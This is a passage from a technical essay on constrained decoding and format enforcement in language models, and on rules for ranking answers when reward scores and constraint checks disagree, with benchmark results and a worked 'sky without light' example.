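1. For each partial text, the program keeps an estimate of how likely the model is to finish it legally. It starts by assuming that every unexplored continuation is legal.
2. When it finds illegal tokens, it lowers the estimate for the current text and for every shorter text leading up to it.
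3. It recalculates the probability of each token already chosen and keeps that token with probability (new probability) / (old probability).
4. If it rejects a token, it returns to that point and draws a different one.

Suppose the model starts with opening A in the earlier example, and the program finds that 90% of the continuations are illegal. A now has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B still has its full 0.1, because the program has not explored it. A's probability falls from 90% to 47%, so the program keeps A about 53% of the time and otherwise switches to B. If it then explores B, it makes a smaller correction for B's illegal continuations. Over many runs, the program chooses each opening exactly 50% of the time.

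In the matrix example, the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55% once the program blocks "rank", so the program goes back more than 99% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on completing function names and writing short programs. These are the results for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B when it takes its top choice:

| Test | No blocking | Blocking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
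| Renamed functions, constructed tasks | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Renamed functions, code from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The gain is largest on the constructed tasks because they were designed to provoke the problem. In these tasks, the model learned a function under its old name, and the new name has a longer prefix. On ordinary programs, the gain is only about four or five points. For two other models, unconstrained generation scored higher than AdapTrack on MBPP. Li and colleagues attribute this to the program that checks whether code is legal, since a correct program should have passed the check unchanged.

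The correction requires more computation. AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than ordinary blocking when the old names were legal, and 60% more often when they weren't.

Backtracking may be harder to apply to prose. In the function-name tests, going back at most two to eight tokens gave nearly all the benefit. With a 100-word limit, the program might have to go back to the first sentence, because it might detect only near the end that the explanation started there was too long.

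### Searching for an answer that also scores well

Correct sampling preserves the language model's own preferences, which may not match a reward model's. DeAL, a method published in 2024, can account for both by treating text generation as a search. It looks ahead at how partial answers might continue and scores them with functions the user chooses, such as a check for required keywords, a length check or a model's estimate of how helpful the answer is.

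Such a search could aim to weight each obedient answer by its original probability times e^(r/β), as in the formula for training with a KL penalty. In the example with two openings, suppose obedient answers score 7 if they start with A and 8 if they start with B. With β = 1, their shares change from 50% each to 27% for A and 73% for B. To choose the opening well, the program has to estimate both the chance of a legal ending and the score that ending would get. This is difficult because developers usually train reward models on finished answers.

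If the search adds points for each required keyword, a high enough reward score can make up for a missing keyword, as in RewardAgent. The search can avoid this by blocking illegal tokens and using the reward score only to choose among the remaining continuations.

### Do forced formats make answers worse?

The best-studied use of constrained decoding is forcing an answer into a format such as JSON. Researchers have disagreed about whether this lowers quality. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) summarizes one team's report that structured output reduced accuracy in reasoning, and a critic's response that the loss came from the prompts and from how the team extracted the answers.

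Lee and colleagues separated two possible causes by asking ten models for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, sometimes only requesting the format and sometimes also blocking tokens that broke it. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, on maths, science and logic questions, compared with answers in no particular format.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
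|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Requesting a format caused most of the loss in the open models. In a comparison using the same prompt, the request lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy from a format request alone. GPT-5.4 nano also did fine with enforced JSON, but its accuracy fell sharply with the other enforced formats, including a drop of 59.4 points on maths in XML.

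Nguyen and colleagues found no such harm from blocking. In one test, models reasoned freely about a word puzzle, and a second step extracted the answer from the same reasoning with or without blocking. Blocking raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The program allowed only answers of a plausible type, so it could prevent some wrong answers as well as formatting errors.

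The two studies also grade answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer even when the format is broken, because they want to measure reasoning separately from formatting. Free writing looks better under the second method. The first result is more relevant to a developer whose software rejects malformed output, and the second to one whose readers can tolerate a formatting error.

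Stronger models seem to handle formats better, up to a point. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. A smaller Claude Haiku model scored 80.7% when the prompt described the required contents in prose, but 52.5% when it asked for the same contents in JSON. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. The paper's explanation is that formatting competes with reasoning when a task is near the limit of a model's ability.

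Accuracy on such questions does not measure whether the writing gets worse. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking five models for open-ended texts in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, without blocking any tokens. An LLM judge's scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the judge was not simply reacting to how the markup looked. When the models first wrote freely and then converted the text to LaTeX, scores fell by only 0.5 to 7.0 points.

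A requested format can also make answers more alike. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity* found this even without token blocking, using questions that have many valid answers, such as naming a precious stone. Best-of-N would then have fewer distinct answers to choose from. The system might avoid that loss by writing several answers freely, choosing one and then converting it to the required format, though it would still have to check that the conversion had not changed the content.

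## How evaluators can rank answers when score and constraint disagree

Evaluators usually work with finished answers, whereas temperature, truncation and blocked words act during generation. Each answer has a reward score and a verifier's result. If the highest-scored answer passes the check, the choice is easy. If it fails, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the two results, and several sensible rules lead to different choices.

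### Five rules applied to four answers

The four answers about the sky respond to a request for a one-sentence explanation without the word "light". A uses "light" and scores 9. B uses "sunlight" and scores 8. C avoids both words and scores 7. D reads "Because of the air." and scores 3. The table shows which answer each rule selects.

| Rule | Whole-word check (A fails) | Substring check (A and B fail) |
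|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | A | A |
| Gate: remove violations, then take the highest score | B | C |
| Penalty: subtract λ points for a violation, then take the highest score | A if λ is below 1, B if it is above 1 | A if λ is below 2, C if it is above 2 |
| Gate with a minimum score of 5 | B | C |
| Report the score and the check separately | No winner | No winner |

The two gates select the same answers here. The only difference is that the plain gate ranks D last among the acceptable answers, while the gate with a minimum score removes it.

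The penalty rule requires the evaluator to decide how bad a violation is. The Bradley-Terry formula gives λ a concrete meaning. If an answer that breaks the constraint should win only when more than a share p of people would prefer it, the penalty is

λ = ln(p / (1 − p))

With λ = 2, an answer that breaks the constraint wins only if the reward model predicts that more than 88 in 100 people would prefer it to the best compliant answer. Requiring 99 in 100 takes a λ of about 4.6. These thresholds apply only to scores trained with that formula, not to an LLM judge's ratings from 1 to 10. The penalty is added to anything the reward model has already deducted for the violation.

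If the penalty is between 1 and 2, an evaluator who makes the check stricter to keep out "sunlight" ends up with an answer that contains "light" itself. With λ = 1.5 and the whole-word check, B wins with 8 points against A's 7.5. Under the substring check, B also loses 1.5 points and falls to 6.5, so A wins with 7.5 against C's 7.

A gate can't make this error, since every answer it keeps has passed the stricter check. The penalty makes it by deducting the same amount for "light" and "sunlight". Deducting 3 points for the exact word and 1.5 for a compound would leave A with 6, B with 6.5 and C with 7.

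### When neither answer is acceptable

If the evaluator has only A and D, the highest score selects A, and the gate selects D, even though D explains almost nothing. The penalty rule selects A unless λ is above 6, and setting λ that high would mean ignoring a preference shared by more than 997 people in 1,000. Separate reporting gives "9, fails" for A and "3, passes" for D.

The gate with a minimum score rejects both answers. That is the most sensible result if the system can still do something else, such as sampling another answer. If more samples don't help, the system can ask the user whether the answer really must avoid the word "light". Asking takes the user's time, so it makes sense to try more samples first, unless the constraint is unclear.

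An evaluator comparing two models usually has neither option. If model M wrote A and model N wrote D, giving either of them a win would be misleading, while recording that neither answer was acceptable is accurate. This can leave much less usable data. If 180 of 300 prompts end that way, only 120 comparisons remain, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from about 6 percentage points to about 9.

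Only the differences between reward scores are meaningful, so a fixed minimum such as 5 is arbitrary. It is safer to set the minimum relative to a reference answer to the same prompt. For example, the evaluator could reject any answer that scores more than 3 points below the reference, since fewer than 5 in 100 people would be expected to prefer such an answer. If C is the reference, D fails because it scores 4 points lower.

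### Should quality ever make up for a violation?

Evaluators have the clearest reason to put the constraint first when software reads the answer. A program that expects JSON may fail on a single missing bracket, which makes the answer worthless however well it is written. No finite penalty captures this, because a high enough score could outweigh it.

When the reader is a person, there is also a good argument for ranking compliance with the constraint above the reward score. The user wrote the constraint, while the reward score predicts what people in general would like. The user doesn't have to explain the constraint, and a score from a model trained on other people's choices is poor evidence that it was unimportant.

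One objection to a gate is that it lets D win, which a minimum score would prevent. A harder objection to answer is that a gate can reject a much better answer over a small violation. Suppose a user asks for at most 100 words, and the evaluator has an excellent answer of 101 words that scores 8 and a mediocre one of 90 words that scores 5. A gate selects the mediocre answer, though most editors would choose the excellent one and cut a word.

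The best case for weighing the score against the constraint is a small violation, such as a 101-word answer when the limit is 100. The penalty can grow with the size of the violation, say by 0.1 points for each extra word. If the 101-word answer starts with a score of 8, it drops to 7.9 and still easily beats the compliant answer. A 150-word answer of the same quality would drop to 3 and lose.

Supporters of the gate can reply that the tolerance should be written into the constraint. The evaluator could announce that answers of up to 105 words pass and longer ones fail, however good they are. The cutoff at 105 would still be sudden, but everyone would know about it in advance.

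Evaluators can also ask where the 0.1 penalty comes from. If nobody has measured it, it is a guess that determines the winner, and its meaning changes when the evaluator switches to a reward model with a different scale. The evaluator could measure it by showing users pairs of answers in which the one that breaks the constraint scores higher by different amounts. If users choose that answer half the time when it leads by 2.5 points, then 2.5 is a reasonable penalty for that kind of violation. A gate is in effect an infinite penalty, and its supporters should also have some reason to think users agree with it.

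Verifier errors are another reason to weigh the constraint against the score rather than use it as a gate. A gate eliminates every answer the verifier wrongly rejects, whereas a very good answer can survive a penalty. In the hand audit of *CAPITU*, about one in six rejected answers had been wrongly rejected.

If an evaluator weighs the reward score against the constraint, as RewardAgent does, a high enough reward score can always outweigh a violation. This is more dangerous when a system draws hundreds of answers or trains on the combined score than when an evaluator scores one answer from each model.

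I expect most evaluators to need both a gate and a graded penalty, since users need some constraints met exactly and others only approximately. A gate suits a required file format or a legal ban, and a graded penalty suits the length of a draft that someone will edit.

### Literal obedience and second-guessing

In October 2026, OpenAI faced a related question when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions give no guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes this as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

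That does not necessarily favor A, because the document also warns against the opposite mistake. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes a model that follows instructions "only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The second is a mistake because the model replaces the person's judgment with its own.

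Each of the simpler ranking rules can make one of these mistakes. A gate that returns D applies the ban too literally. Choosing the highest-scoring answer, A, optimizes for approval and amounts to deciding that the user did not really mean the ban.

A better approach is to treat both the constraint and the request as evidence of what the person values. The constraint is strong evidence because the person took the trouble to write it. Someone who asks for an explanation without "light" presumably wants an explanation and wants it without that word, and A and D each meet only one of those wants.

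According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new guidance on ambiguous instructions, a model should cover all the possibilities where it can and seek clarification as needed. C covers both readings of the ban. It scores one point less than B, so we would still expect about 27 in 100 people to prefer it to B. The lower score seems a small drawback for an answer that is allowed under every reading of the rule.

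The Model Spec gives OpenAI's view of how its own models should act and does not survey users. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The choice between A and D is one such difficult case when the system can neither try again nor ask.

### What one number hides

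Some evaluators prefer not to combine quality and constraint satisfaction into one score. Suppose model M obeys 90% of constraints with an average quality score of 4, and model N obeys 60% with an average of 8. If each violation carries a penalty of λ, M's combined average is 4 − 0.1λ and N's is 8 − 0.4λ, so N ranks higher until λ exceeds about 13. Publishing both original numbers lets readers apply their own λ, which they can't do with only the combined score. A leaderboard that reports only constraint satisfaction would put M first without showing how much lower its quality score is.

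Two separate averages may still not show whether the same answers do well on both measures, which is the most important fact. The table shows invented data for 100 answers from each of two other models.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good, obeys | 50 | 0 |
| Poor, obeys | 0 | 50 |
| Good, breaks the constraint | 0 | 50 |
| Poor, breaks the constraint | 50 | 0 |

Models P and Q each comply with the constraint in half of their answers, and half of each model's answers are good. But half of P's answers are both good and compliant, which is what the user needs, while none of Q's are. Evaluators who report quality and compliance separately should therefore publish the counts for all four combinations, or at least the share of answers that are both good and compliant.

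Reporting score and constraint compliance separately can narrow the choice of answers, but it doesn't always pick the single answer a chatbot has to return. One answer *Pareto dominates* another, and is clearly better, if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. Under the whole-word check, B dominates C and D, which leaves A and B. Under the substring check, A dominates B and C dominates D, which leaves A and C. Someone still has to choose between the remaining two based on how much the ban matters.

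### Ranking answers under several constraints

Dominance is also useful when a prompt has several constraints. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, built a test of reward models and LLM judges around it. Each of their 842 instructions comes with a checklist, averaging about five constraints, and several answers from the same language model. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. Counting the words and letters in the four answers gives these results:

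| Answer | At least 8 words | At most 10 letters | Lists the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The brown fox is runing." | No | No | No |
| "She sees bees at the tree." | No | Yes | No |
| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat." (with list) | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I see three green trees in the street." (with list) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sentence about the trees dominates the other three, and every other sentence dominates the misspelled one about the fox. Neither the cat sentence nor the bee sentence dominates the other. The cat sentence meets more constraints, so a simple count would rank it higher, but the bee sentence meets the letter limit, which is arguably the point of the exercise. IF-RewardBench leaves such pairs unranked and does not test judges on them.

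The benchmark records these relations as a *preference graph*, in which an arrow points from one answer to another that dominates it. For constraints that no existing script could check, two annotators judged each answer independently and a third person inspected samples of their work. Reviewers then removed doubtful arrows, such as those where both answers broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly. On average, only about 11 of the 28 possible pairs among eight answers ended up with an arrow.

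This leaves many pairs unranked, but it makes the remaining rankings more trustworthy. A developer who needs a complete ranking also has to specify, for example, weights for the constraints or an order of importance.

Checklists can include the request as well as the constraints, as in AdvancedIF (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts with grading criteria written by experts. This helps catch thin answers, but evaluators still need a ranking rule. Suppose a checklist for the sky example has three items: explains the color, uses one sentence, and avoids "light". A and D each satisfy two, so they tie. If the checklist's writer splits the first item into "mentions scattering" and "says that blue scatters more than red", A satisfies three of four and D still satisfies two, so A wins because of how the checklist was divided.

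### Can judges see the violation?

All these rules depend on the evaluator noticing that an answer broke the constraint. LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of whether LLM judges notice. It has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it but sometimes looks more attractive, for example because its tone is more engaging. Wen and colleagues now find that strong judges score close to the maximum on it.

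Malik and colleagues based the Focus part of RewardBench 2 on LLMBar. They had a language model change a prompt slightly, so that answers to the altered prompt missed the point of the original. Trained reward models were very good at rejecting these answers. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.4% on these items but only 37.2% on checkable constraints. This is a good reason to combine a reward model, which can catch answers that miss the request, with a verifier, which can catch those that break the rule.

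IF-RewardBench is harder, partly because its constraints include style, situation and other things a short program cannot check. It uses Kendall's correlation to measure how well a judge's ranking agrees with the human one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.6 means the judge orders about 80% of the pairs correctly. Judges assessed the answers either item by item against a checklist or without one.

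| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 |

The Skywork model had the best constraint score among the trained reward models discussed earlier, 66.2% on RewardBench 2. Here it ranked only about 57% of pairs correctly, and no dedicated reward model did better. The LLM judges date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than the ones in the table.

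The checklist seems to help judges mainly by helping them find the constraints. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it when the instruction was a single message. But when some constraints were in a system prompt, DeepSeek's correlation was 0.415 with the checklist and 0.208 without it.

Judges were much better at confirming that an answer followed a constraint than at catching violations. Wen and colleagues measured both with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.840 on constraints that answers followed and 0.251 on those they broke. About three-quarters of the constraints were followed, so a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 on followed constraints. Even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.681 on violations, compared with 0.744 for people.

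Asking a judge several times and taking the majority vote can help. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's correlation with the checklist from 0.422 to 0.484, but raised Qwen3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296. Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its correlation to 0.284.

None of this shows how a judge should choose between A and D. IF-RewardBench excludes pairs in which the answer that followed fewer constraints was better written, to measure instruction following alone. LLMBar includes appealing answers that violate the instructions, but it treats the answer that follows them as correct by definition. These benchmarks can show whether a judge detects a violation, but not how much quality a user would give up to avoid one.

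### How far apart the scores should be

A ranking can have the right order and still be fragile. Malik and colleagues test for this with the Ties test in RewardBench 2, which has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They check whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers.

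Suppose a reward model gives the right answers "red" and "green" 8 and 7.5 points, and the wrong answer "brown" 5. The right answers differ by 0.5 points, and the lower one leads the wrong answer by 2.5, so the scores pass both parts of the test. If "green" had 5.5 points, the order would still be right, but "red" would lead "green" by 2.5 points, and "green" would lead "brown" by only 0.5. An arbitrary preference between right answers would then affect the scores more than correctness. The leading models of 2025 scored from 60.6% to 88.3% on the test.

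The same principle can guide the choice of λ. Under the whole-word check, B and C are both good, valid answers, and they differ by 1 point. A penalty just above 2 puts A below both, but only just below C. λ has to be above 3 to make the gap between C and A larger than the gap between B and C.

The extra distance protects against noise. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If A is 1 point below C, the errors will reverse the order about 8% of the time. With a 3-point gap, they almost never will.

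If D counts as valid because it passes the check, the valid answers differ by 5 points, and λ would have to be above 11 for A to fall far enough below D. The evaluator should therefore decide which answers are good enough to count as valid before setting the penalty. The principle also assumes that valid answers are about equally good. This holds for colors of the rainbow but often not for essays, where a large gap between two compliant answers may be justified.

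### A procedure to write down before scoring

The five rules and two checks can make A, B or C the winner, so an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can get almost any result. Writing the following down first prevents that:

1. **What a violation costs.** For each constraint, state whether any violation makes the answer useless or only somewhat worse. Use a gate for the first kind. For the second, state the tolerance and the penalty.
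2. **Which checks count.** Report a strict and a loose result, as IFEval does, wherever people could reasonably read the constraint in two ways, and decide what happens to answers that pass only one check.
3. **What the request requires.** List the content an acceptable answer needs, and set the minimum score relative to a reference answer.
4. **How the tools did on known cases.** Write a few sample answers, including a good one that breaks the constraint and an empty one that obeys it, and have people label them. OpenAI tests its grading criteria for the Model Spec this way. When the grader and the human label disagree, reviewers find out whether the fault lies in the criteria, the grader's reading of them or the label.
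5. **How to rank what remains.** Remove answers that fail a gate or the minimum, subtract any penalties from the rest, and rank them by score. State how small a gap counts as a tie.
6. **What to do if nothing remains.** A system that serves users can draw a fixed number of further answers and then ask the user. An evaluator comparing models records that no answer was acceptable.
7. **What to publish.** Give the four counts of good and poor answers that obey and break the constraints, and say whether the other check would have changed the winner.

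In the sky example, an evaluator might treat the ban as a gate, with the substring check as the strict version and the whole-word check as the loose one. The evaluator could also prefer an answer that passes both checks to one that passes only the loose check, unless the first scores more than 2 points lower. The gate then removes A, and the minimum removes D. C wins because it passes both checks and scores only 1 point less than B, which passes only the loose check. If C had scored 5, B would have won, and the evaluator would have had to report that the winning answer contains "sunlight".
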